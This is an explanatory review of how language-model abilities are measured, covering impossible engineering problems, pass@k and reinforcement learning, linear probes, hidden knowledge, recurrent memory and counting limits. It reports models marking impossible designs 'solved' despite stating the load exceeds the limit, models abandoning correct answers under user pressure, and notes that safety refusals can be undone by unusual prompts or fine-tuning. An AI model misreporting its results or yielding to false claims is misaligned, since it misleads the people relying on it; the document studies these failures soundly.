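The format of a question still matters a lot for some recent models. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested twelve models on engineering problems, some of which were physically impossible (*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, 2026). The problems involved either a steel beam that collapses above a certain load or a spinning disk that bursts above a certain speed. Two independent methods gave the exact limit for each design, so they could set the load or speed at a known percentage above or below it.

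The beam problems asked for four quantities. Three of them don't depend on the stated load, but the fourth, the bending moment left after loading and unloading, has no valid value if the beam has already collapsed. Models had to label the whole reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Separate questions asked only for the limit. The table gives the results for five of the models:

| Model | Limits calculated precisely enough | Possible beams solved | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected |
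|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 |

Imprecise calculation can't explain why Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini accepted so many impossible beams. Some loads exceeded the collapse limit by 10% or 30%, while no model's median error in calculating that limit was more than 0.014%. The test also needs possible designs, as GPT-6-Luna's results show. The model rejected nearly every impossible beam, but it also wrongly rejected 18 of the 38 possible ones and solved only two.

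Yang and Wang then made new designs and asked some of the models only whether the stated load or speed was achievable. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini rejected all 20 it received. Neither rejected a possible one. When asked for full answers to the same problems, Opus 5 accepted 21 of its 40 impossible designs, despite instructions to decline if any quantity had no valid value. Gemini accepted 6 of its 20 and returned no answer in some other calls. Someone who saw only the full answers could have concluded that these models were poor judges of what is physically possible.

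A correct answer to the short question doesn't prove that the model made the same judgment while writing the full answer. But in 10 of the 21 replies in which Opus 5 accepted an impossible design, it wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit and still returned "solved". In 5 more, it gave a limit below the stated value, so the reply contained the numbers needed for the comparison.

The reason for the contradiction is still unclear. The original problems didn't specify which of two beam sections governs the strength at the middle support, and the stronger one would make most of the impossible beams possible. When Yang and Wang specified the section, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of 20 impossible problems. They also suspected that models accept an impossible problem so that they can give the quantities that do have valid answers. If so, asking for more of those quantities should have made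 rejections rarer, but Opus 5's rejections rose from 14 to 18 out of 20.

Changing the instructions helped on some designs but not others. On the original beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 with the ordinary instructions, 10 with a clearer rule for declining, and 14 when each quantity had its own label. The advantage of separate labels didn't carry over consistently to new designs. The study covers only two kinds of problem, and no human checked how its software classified the replies.

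### Bringing out an ability

Elicitation is the prompting, sampling or training that researchers use to bring out an ability a model may have. One of the simplest methods is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that these examples help a model try the intended task, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

Comparisons between people and language models can mislead when only the people are prepared for the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Unlike the models, the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

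Harding and Sharadin therefore argue that a fair comparison uses the prompt that works best for each model, even if the prompts differ. Because the best prompt could be one that contains the answer, they count only conditions in which the model is still trying to do the task. A model that copies an answer from its prompt fails their test for trying.

Training can also make a model less likely to use an ability it has. Companies often use human preferences to train models to refuse harmful requests, but unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning can make the models comply again. Models trained to withhold an ability show that prompting alone can underestimate what a model can do.

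Sampling many answers to the same question can reveal abilities that a single answer would miss. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), the chance that it fails all 256 attempts (k = 256) is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. It therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. Pass@k for a set of problems is the average of this chance over the set.

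### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Models trained this way usually solve more problems on the first attempt. They may have learned new solutions, or they may just be more likely to produce solutions that the original model (the base model) already found occasionally. Researchers have used pass@k with a large k to investigate which is true, because the base model should produce even its occasional solutions if it gets enough attempts.

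Several results suggest that the training mostly makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over four test sets, first-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell below the base model's after about 300 training steps and kept falling.

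Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between problems. The training reinforces solutions the model already finds easily, which makes correct solutions to other problems less likely. To measure this, they tracked the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written and found that it fell during training. Larger drops in this probability were associated with larger drops in pass@128.

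Very hard problems can't correct this imbalance. In a common form of the training, the model learns from the difference between each solution's reward and the group's average reward. If every solution in the group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and so are the differences. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight solutions has a 0.8% chance of containing a correct one. The rest of the time, the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem.

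In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this explanation to design a different training method. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of these problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

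This is good evidence that the set of problems a model can solve within 256 attempts isn't fixed. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve.

These comparisons depend on pass@256 measuring what a model can do. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Pass@k* that a large k rewards lucky guesses. On one set of probability problems, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and a base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. A program that picked at random, with equal probability, from 30 values would have a 99.98% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. UNIFORM would also reach a pass@k near 100% if k were large enough.

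The objection is weaker for problems with more possible answers. The AIME, a mathematics competition that both Nguyen and Cai used, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would produce the correct answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. That is still enough to affect a comparison, particularly if training leaves a model with fewer distinct guesses.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ instead, the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. At k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on τ below 1.2%, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds at least about once in a hundred attempts.

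Reinforcement learning looks much better when Cover@τ is set to count only problems that a model solves reliably. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems that differed from the training problems. The base model solved 1.1% of them in at least 80% of attempts, compared with 23.3% after the most successful form of reinforcement learning they tested. But one of the methods did worse than the base model on a different set of problems.

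These results are compatible with the decline in pass@256, because they concern a different level of reliability. They also don't show that training created new solutions, since a problem that goes from 2% success to 85% newly counts as solved at the 80% level even though the base model could already solve it sometimes. Better evidence would be success on problems that the base model had failed in a very large number of attempts and whose solutions are too complex to guess, such as programs that must pass many tests. For now, ordinary reinforcement learning seems to do more to make solutions reliable than to find new ones, at least in the models these three groups trained. None of those had more than 8 billion parameters, so this may differ in larger models trained for much longer.

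### What a claim of inability requires

Before claiming that a model can't add lists of thirty numbers, a researcher should check that it can add lists of three in the same format. Failure on the short lists would suggest a problem with the question. The model's answers to the long lists should also change with the numbers and not with the wording. If they don't, the researcher needs to find out whether the model is refusing, guessing or doing some other task.

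The researcher should then remove demands that aren't part of addition, for example by letting the model choose between possible sums, and compare its accuracy with chance. A claim that the model can't add thirty numbers at all also requires tests in which it can write out its working. If the model fails only when it has to answer directly, the claim should be limited to direct answers.

Repeated failure puts an upper limit on a model's success rate but doesn't show that success is impossible. If the model gets one list wrong in all of 256 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is about 1.2% per attempt, which is low enough to call the model unreliable on that list.

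The researcher could also fine-tune the model on lists of up to ten numbers and test it on lists of thirty. Success would show that the original failure was not a capability limit, but failure might only mean that the training was poorly chosen. Fine-tuning on lists of thirty as well, then testing on new lists of that length, would help to distinguish poorly chosen training from a capability limit.

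Even a model that fails all these tests may contain a working method that some other process overrides. Millière and Rathkopf report, for example, that the small networks that learned clock-style arithmetic did better on new problems once training had removed memorized answers that interfered with their general method. Showing that the model has no way of adding thirty numbers therefore also requires evidence from its hidden states.

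## Telling missing information from unused information

A model that gets the sum of thirty numbers wrong may have lost the running total, or it may have the total in its hidden states but not use it in its answer. Both failures could produce the same wrong sum, so researchers use linear probes and interventions to tell them apart.

### How to probe a model

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. To test whether a hidden state h indicates that the running total is above 100, for example, the probe calculates

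u · h + b,

which means multiplying each number in h by its own weight in u, adding up the results, and adding a constant b. A positive result counts as "yes". The researcher runs the model on many lists, saves the hidden state from one layer each time, and labels it with the true answer. A standard fitting procedure called logistic regression then finds the u and b that best reproduce the labels. The model's own weights don't change.

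The researcher then tests the probe on new lists, because hidden states often contain thousands of numbers, enough for a probe to fit a few hundred labels by coincidence. The test should exclude near-copies of the training lists. The researcher also has to choose the layer without looking at the test results, because the best of several dozen test scores is partly luck.

Good accuracy on new lists still doesn't show that the model computed the total. Longer lists tend to have larger totals, so the probe could succeed by detecting length. Training a second probe only on simple features of the raw input, such as length, shows how accurate a probe can be with such shortcuts alone. Another useful comparison is a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights, because its random combinations of the input may happen to make the total easy to read. A probe trained on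 shuffled labels should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the test is probably flawed.

As a last step, the researcher could intervene by saving the hidden state from a list that adds up to 120 and inserting it at the same point while the model processes a list that adds up to 80. If the answer moves towards 120, the model uses something in that state. Replacing the whole state changes everything in it, so a more precise intervention moves h only along u. If that doesn't change the answer, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use at that point.

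### Why a probe can succeed where the model fails

A hidden state made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and u is a direction in that space. The output layer also reads hidden states along particular directions. It has a learned list of weights w for every token, and a token's score is h · w. After "The keys to the cabinet", the choice between "are" and "is" depends only on whether

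h · (w_are − w_is)

is positive or negative. Differences between hidden states that are perpendicular to this direction have no effect on the choice. A probe doesn't have this restriction, because it learns its own direction from labelled examples.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is always −0.5. If w_are − w_is is (0.2, 1), its dot product with the hidden state is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for plural subjects and −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 for singular ones, so the model always writes "is". A probe that reads only the first number can still tell plural from singular every time. If w_are − w_is were (1, 0.2), the dot products would be 0.9 and −1.1, and the model would always choose the correct verb from the same hidden states.

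He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a real case of this in Pythia-1B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. After 1,000 training steps, the hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" favoured "is" when combined with the output weights from that step, but "are" when combined with the output weights from the end of training. In this model and a larger one, probes could tell singular from plural subjects before the model's output weights expressed the difference.

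He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the output weights learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner and hardly changed the models' final quality. They trained only one model per setting, but this is still better evidence about the cause than a probe alone could give. The result applies mainly to early training, when the output weights are still changing a lot. In a finished model, information that a probe finds in a middle layer may instead be lost in later layers.

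### What it means for a model to know a fact

A fact can be missing from a model's answer for three reasons. It may be absent from the weights, it may be in the weights but not brought into the hidden states by the question, or it may be in the hidden states but have no effect on the output.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines three nested knowledge boundaries. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that could express it. A model passes a pair if it gives the answer a probability above some cut-off.

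| Boundary | What lies inside it |
|---|---|
| Outward | Knowledge for which the model passes every pair that researchers tested |
| Parametric | Knowledge in the model's weights, for which it passes at least one possible pair |
| Universal | Everything known to humans that such pairs can express |

A model might name a novel's author when asked "Who wrote it?" but not when asked "Whose work is it?". The survey calls such a fact prompt-sensitive known knowledge, which is inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward one. Testing more wordings can only shrink the outward boundary, since the model has to answer all of them correctly. Placing a fact outside the parametric boundary is always provisional, as is calling a failure a capability limit, because an untested wording might still produce the right answer. Automated searches for wordings can strengthen the case.

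The parametric boundary is supposed to describe what a model's weights contain, but the test for it is what the model outputs. If a fact were in the weights but no wording of the question could bring it out, the definition would count it as unknown.

### Facts that a model recognizes but does not write

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) looks for facts that show up in a model's hidden states but not in its answers. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

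The researchers asked three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) about 1,700 questions on who married, wrote, manufactured or released something. Each model wrote about 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model judged which were correct. If the reference answer was missing, the researchers added it. The external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of responding "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could already answer.

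One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranked all eight correctly, compared with five for the probability of "True" and three for the probability of writing the answer.

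The probe did better than the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its score was 40% higher on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the models whether an answer was true always worked better than using the probability that they would write it, so a different question could still get some of the information they failed to write.

In 7.2% of the questions, a model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked that answer above every wrong one. Repeated sampling would have missed these cases. Luck could explain some of them. No correct answer appeared in 56% of the questions, and these cases are about one in eight of those. Random scores would put the right answer first that often if each question had about seven different wrong answers. A thousand attempts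 at naming an obscure person's spouse probably produce many more than seven, so luck probably explains few of them.

A more general weakness is that the probe was trained and the external scores weren't, so it may have learned what correct answers about manufacturers or record labels tend to look like. The probe is also given the answer it judges, so its task is recognition rather than recall. A person can often pick a name from a list without being able to think of it unprompted. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, and another wording might have brought out some of the hidden facts.

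The practical gain was small. When the researchers chose the sampled answer that the probe scored highest, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32% if the reference answer had always been among the sampled answers.

### Facts that a model abandons under pressure

A model can also stop giving a correct answer partway through a conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with questions that a model answered correctly when asked in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the answer, insisted on a specific false answer, and finally appealed to an authority. As soon as the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again under various conditions.

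In a set of questions that the researchers had audited, Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer in 98 cases. When they asked again, it was correct 28.6% of the time in the same conversation and 85.7% in a fresh one. The wording of the final question also differed between the two conditions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation. In a smaller test that used the same final wording in both conditions, Llama was correct in 16 of 46 cases after the full conversation and in 42 of 46 after only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement.

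The false claims may not be the only cause. In a related test, the researchers deleted all the text pressuring Llama but kept the original question and Llama's correct answer. Llama was correct in only 23 of 46 cases, compared with 42 when they deleted the question and answer too. The final prompt included an instruction to disregard any prior claims, which Llama may have applied to its earlier answer.

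Other models behaved differently. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek accepted false answers about as readily as Llama, but it answered correctly in all 62 cases when asked again in the same conversation, and in 54 when asked in a fresh one. Across five models, 58 of 126 answers after a full conversation were not correct, but 20 of these endorsed the false claim, while 36 hedged or declined to answer.

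A fresh conversation uses the same weights, so the facts Llama recovered had been in them throughout. It is less clear what happened in its hidden states, which Dutta and colleagues didn't examine. The correct answer may have been there without affecting the output, or the conversation may have kept Llama from retrieving it at all. Probing the hidden states at the final question would help distinguish these explanations.

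### Storage failures and read-out failures

The same distinction is easier to study in recurrent models, which keep their memory in one place. While a transformer can attend to every earlier token, a recurrent model compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory, which it updates with each new token. If it can't recall something, either the memory doesn't contain it (a storage failure) or the model can't retrieve it (a read-out failure).

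Mamba is a recurrent architecture that decides how much of each token to store. In simplified form, each layer updates its memory h by

h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t,

where x_t represents the current token, A and B_t are weights, and Δ_t is a "gate" that the layer calculates from the token. If A is −1, a gate of 0.01 preserves 99% of the old memory and adds little of the new token. A gate of 3 preserves only 5% and stores the new token strongly.

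In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on recalling a number from a phone book. They named the person before the phone book, so the models only had to remember one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books, which suggests the models had trouble recognizing which entry to store.

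To examine the memory directly, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with twenty possible professions and trained probes to identify the right one. The profession was harder to decode without the word "target" and became decodable only in later layers. This suggests a storage failure, but the probe result alone is not enough to determine whether the information was missing or just harder to read.

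The interventions are stronger evidence. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the correct phone number's roughly ten tokens from a run with the word "target" into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level the word itself produced. Copying the gate values in the other direction removed the benefit. Scaling the same gates up brought accuracy close to 100%, and scaling them down brought it close to zero. The memory was therefore large enough to hold the number, and the models failed because they didn't store it strongly enough.

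Further probes suggest that the information was missing from the memory because the signal identifying the right entry came too late. With the word "target", the researchers could decode whether an entry was the right one after one or two layers. Without it, they could decode this only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected it several layers later. By then, the text had already passed through many of the layers where storage matters most.

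*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) describes a failure that looks like the opposite. Aquino-Michaels trained recurrent networks with only about 78,000 parameters to remember pairs of symbols among a lot of noise. Given the first symbol of a pair (the key), the network had to produce the second. Many networks never got much above 3% accuracy, which is chance.

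Aquino-Michaels then tried to decode the pairs directly from the memories of these failed networks. Using each pair's own stored key, he recovered the second symbol 52.3% of the time. With a different pair's key, he recovered it only about 5% of the time, so the decoder wasn't just guessing common symbols. He concludes that the memories were partly intact but the failed networks hadn't learned to read them.

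This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than for Mamba. The same method recovered 88% to 98% of the pairs in networks that had learned the task, so the failed networks also had a storage problem. The decoder also had an advantage, because it received the right key while the network had to work out its own query. Aquino-Michaels gave networks the stored key as their query, but this reduced accuracy from over 90% to between 19% and 40% even in networks that worked. The intervention therefore couldn't test whether a better query would have fixed the failed ones. This kind of network adds pairs to its memory whatever its weights are, so comparing it with an untrained network would show how much of the 52% came from learning.

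### When an untrained network does just as well

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests how well models understand sensor recordings from industrial robots. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recordings of robots that were either working normally or had a fault. They trained probes on the model's hidden states to detect whether there was a fault and identify which of six faults it was, and they also asked the model the same questions.

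| Source of the answer | Is there a fault? | Which fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 83% | 49% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 84% | 52% |
| Probe on simple statistics of the recording | 83% | 30% |
| The model's own answer | 37% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |

The probe found information that was already easy to read in the input. The untrained network did just as well as the trained one, and so did averages and extremes taken directly from the recording. The first and fourth rows of the table alone would suggest that Qwen had learned to detect faults but couldn't report them.

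Qwen scored 37% because it answered "yes" for every recording, and most recordings had no fault. Always answering "no" would have scored about 63%, which is a fairer baseline for the probe's 83% than random guessing.

*FactoryBench* classifies the failure to detect faults as a read-out failure. The label fits, since the information was in the hidden states but didn't reach the answer. However, hidden states usually preserve much of the prompt, so the same could be true of almost any question that can be answered from the prompt. The label is more informative when the answer is easier to decode from the trained model than from an untrained network. By that standard, Qwen showed no sign of having learned to represent either the presence or the type of fault, although the test sets were small (151 and 61 items).

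### What a probe leaves open

Information that a model has learned to represent may not affect its answer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested models that process both images and text. The models saw cards describing items and had to choose a combination that stayed within a budget and met several other conditions. Gemma 3 27B read every card correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but with eight cards it chose a valid combination only 19.75% of the time.

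Reading a card on its own is a different task from using it in a decision, so the researchers also asked some models about individual cards while showing all eight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question correctly for 362 sets of cards but chose a valid combination for only 5.8% of those sets. Finding the right cards wasn't the main obstacle either, since four of the models found them in 66% to 98% of cases when the instructions described the items to pick.

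Dai and colleagues then trained probes on hidden states from just before the models began to answer. The probes could decode information about which items belonged to the valid combination, even though the models often chose a different one. Replacing hidden states with ones from clean runs corrected some of the failed decisions, at depths that varied between models. This shows that the decisions depend on those states, but not that they depend on the particular information the probes found, because the replacement changed everything else in the states as well.

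Changing activations only along the probe's direction avoids that problem, but it can change the answer through a number that never decides it when the model runs normally. In the example with two numbers, the model writes "is" for both singular and plural subjects. Raising the first number from 1 to 3 makes the result 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the model switches to "are". An intervention is more convincing if it uses values that the model itself produces, as the copied Mamba gates did.

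A probe can also fail to find information that is there. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two numbers in a hidden state have the same sign and "no" when they have opposite signs. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can't be fully accurate, but the sign of the two numbers' product always gives the answer. Later layers of a model can do such calculations. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a linear probe with that training data couldn't find the information at one place in the network. If non-linear probes and probes at other layers and tokens also fail, the information is more likely to be missing, but this doesn't prove it. For this reason, the study of counting in the next section uses both probes and interventions.

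### Probing for the step where reasoning fails

A probe that could detect when a chain of thought goes wrong would let a developer stop the model at that step and have it try again. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested how close probes come to this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems.

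They first divided wrong solutions into three types by restarting the model from many points in each solution, usually eight or sixteen times per point. In a "capability gap", the model hardly ever reached the right answer, even from the beginning. In a "near miss", it could still recover from every point they tested. In the remaining cases, it could recover up to a certain step, after which it almost always failed. A capability gap in this sense is a much weaker claim than a capability limit, since eight failures out of eight are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%.

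The researchers then trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The probe reached 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only text features, such as sentence length and how often the model went back to check its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The hidden states therefore improved the prediction only slightly.

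The probe was worst at the failures where it would have been most useful. For the 8B model, it rated 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the near misses. But a second probe, which the researchers trained differently on the same layers, tended to give the near misses higher scores, so the first result doesn't establish that the hidden states make a solution ruined by one step look better than a near miss. The two probes differed in several ways, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Because their results conflict, neither probe's score can simply be treated as the model's own confidence.

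No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone. For the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find the step didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat it in one of two versions.

A probe's performance can also depend on the form in which it receives the information. The researchers trained classifiers to separate capability gaps from solutions ruined by one step. The classifiers did better with a much larger set of numbers, which a separate tool calculates from the model's internal activity, than with the hidden states. For the 8B model, the larger set gave an AUROC 0.055 higher than the best method that didn't look inside the model. Testing only the hidden states would have underestimated what can be learned from the network's activity.

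The failing step may be hard to find for a more basic reason, which is that the hidden states just after the model writes a step may not determine whether it is the failing one. Even a perfect probe could then miss it. Subhnil and colleagues define the failing step by whether the model can still recover from that step or any later one in the solution. The model hasn't yet written those later steps, and random token sampling will affect what they contain.

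## Counting identical items: a limit traced inside the network

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured one boundary in 205 models and then looked for its cause inside six of them. Each model had to count the identical items in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a, a" and reply with only the number.

Counting a's requires no knowledge, but every a changes the total, which can't be read from any single a. In a list of different numbers, a model can write "42 so far, after the 25" and find the 25 again later. In a list of a's, it can write "42 so far" but can't tell from that note which a comes next. People avoid this problem by crossing items off with a pencil, but a model can't mark its input.

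### Estimating a counting capacity

Dai and Fan asked each model to count increasing numbers of items, starting from one, and accepted only exact answers. They disabled tools such as code, which would have made the task trivial. They tested many models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements.

The first wrong answer would be a poor threshold, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead assume that a model is right at a rate p₁ up to some length and at a rate p₂ beyond it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. They choose the cut that makes the observed answers most probable. If the model is right c₁ times at the first k lengths and c₂ times at the remaining n − k, the log-likelihood of a cut after k is

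ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂),

where p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The length at the best cut is the model's counting capacity.

Suppose a model gets every length from 1 to 7 right except 4, and every length from 8 to 12 wrong except 10. The best cut comes after 7, with p₁ = 6/7, p₂ = 1/5 and ℓ = −5.4. A single success rate of 7/12 for all lengths gives ℓ = −8.2. Two rates can fit the data more closely than one, so Dai and Fan accept a boundary only if the improvement is greater than ln n. Here the improvement is 2.8 and ln 12 is 2.5, so the capacity is 7.

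This method assumes a sudden drop, so it can't show that the drop is sudden. To test the assumption, Dai and Fan scanned the region around the boundary five more times in ten models and pooled the results. In the nine models where they could measure the drop's width, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of one tenth of the model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right 80% of the time at 313 items but only 20% at 345. A constant error rate per item would produce a far more gradual fall.

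For most of these models, the boundary was in nearly the same place in every scan. Scans that started from short lists varied more, and one scan could differ by 20% to 30% from others of the same model, so small differences between models mean little. The pattern of errors is still stable enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned eight product names that a reseller advertised as versions of Claude. All eight had capacities of 460 to 480 and slips at the same lengths, and the operator later confirmed that all eight names used a single model.

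### How models lose count

The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window (the amount of text a model accepts) grew about eighty-fold. Only four of the models date from 2023, so the exact growth in capacity is uncertain. Capacity fell in one product line, from about 620 for Claude Opus 4.6 to between 109 and 179 for Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

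Beyond the limit, the wrong answers follow patterns. Some are off by a constant amount, so the answer still goes up by one when the list gets one item longer. Others look like guesses, because the model gives the same round number for lists of many different lengths.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit. It often made the same error when it had to answer in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so it wasn't just getting a digit wrong as it wrote the number. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, Gemini was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths of up to 479, although its capacity for the full count was about 350. It could evidently keep track of the units after it had lost track of the hundreds. But Gemini reasons before it answers, so it may have lost track of the hundreds in its reasoning text.

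Changing the symbol or the separator can greatly change a model's counting capacity, whereas a general counter would work equally well for any symbol. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the a's and to 19 when section signs (§) did. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick counted to 55 with "a" and to 5 with "aa". The number of tokens per item explained little of this variation.

Dai and Fan tested sixteen models with eleven formats each. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in log capacity, and differences between formats accounted for 6%. The rest came from noise or from formats affecting some models more than others. The models' share is large partly because these sixteen differ so much in capacity. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, it was 39%. A counting capacity is therefore a threshold for one model with one format.

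### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. Some models gained or lost a lot:

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 382 | 290 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
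| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

"At least" means that the model used up its allowance of 8,192 tokens before wrong answers established a boundary. This happened in 16 of the 77 pairs. When Dai and Fan quadrupled the allowance for those models, the median change across all 77 pairs rose from zero to one item, but 10 of the 16 results were still only lower bounds.

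Dai and Fan classified 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In the most common kind of failure, with 247 cases, the model wrote out its own list and counted that, often stopping at a round number. Correct answers didn't always follow from the visible reasoning either. One model abandoned its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. Some developers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so these texts may be incomplete.

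Dai and Fan attribute the lack of improvement to the absence of landmarks. To support this, they gave three models long tasks in which every step had distinct text. Claude Sonnet 5, which counts identical items up to about 90, followed a chain of 299 links, in which each word points to the next, and kept a running total through at least 320 changes.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. When Dai and Fan asked Sonnet 5 to copy the a's instead of counting them, it made exact copies of up to 448 items, which required stopping at the right place without any landmarks. If it could number each item as it copied, it should be able to count to 448 too. Perhaps it loses its place once there are numbers between the a's, or perhaps it seldom tries numbering them.

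None of the prompts Dai and Fan tried raised the capacity above what they measured with their basic prompt. But they only changed the format or the reasoning setting, or added neutral text before the task. They didn't test better instructions, worked examples or fine-tuning, so the results don't establish a capability limit.

### Reading the count from hidden states

To look for the cause, Dai and Fan examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the count from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at four depths in each network. The training lists were short enough for the model to count, and they tested the probes on counts that weren't in the training data.

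When the count was within a model's capacity, the best readings came from early layers. Rounded to a whole number, they matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

Dai and Fan then applied the same probes to lists just past the limit. If the hidden states tracked the count as before, the probe's reading would rise by one with each extra item. In the earliest layer they probed, it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, it fell as the count rose in all six models. The reading matched the exact count no more than 11% of the time in any layer.

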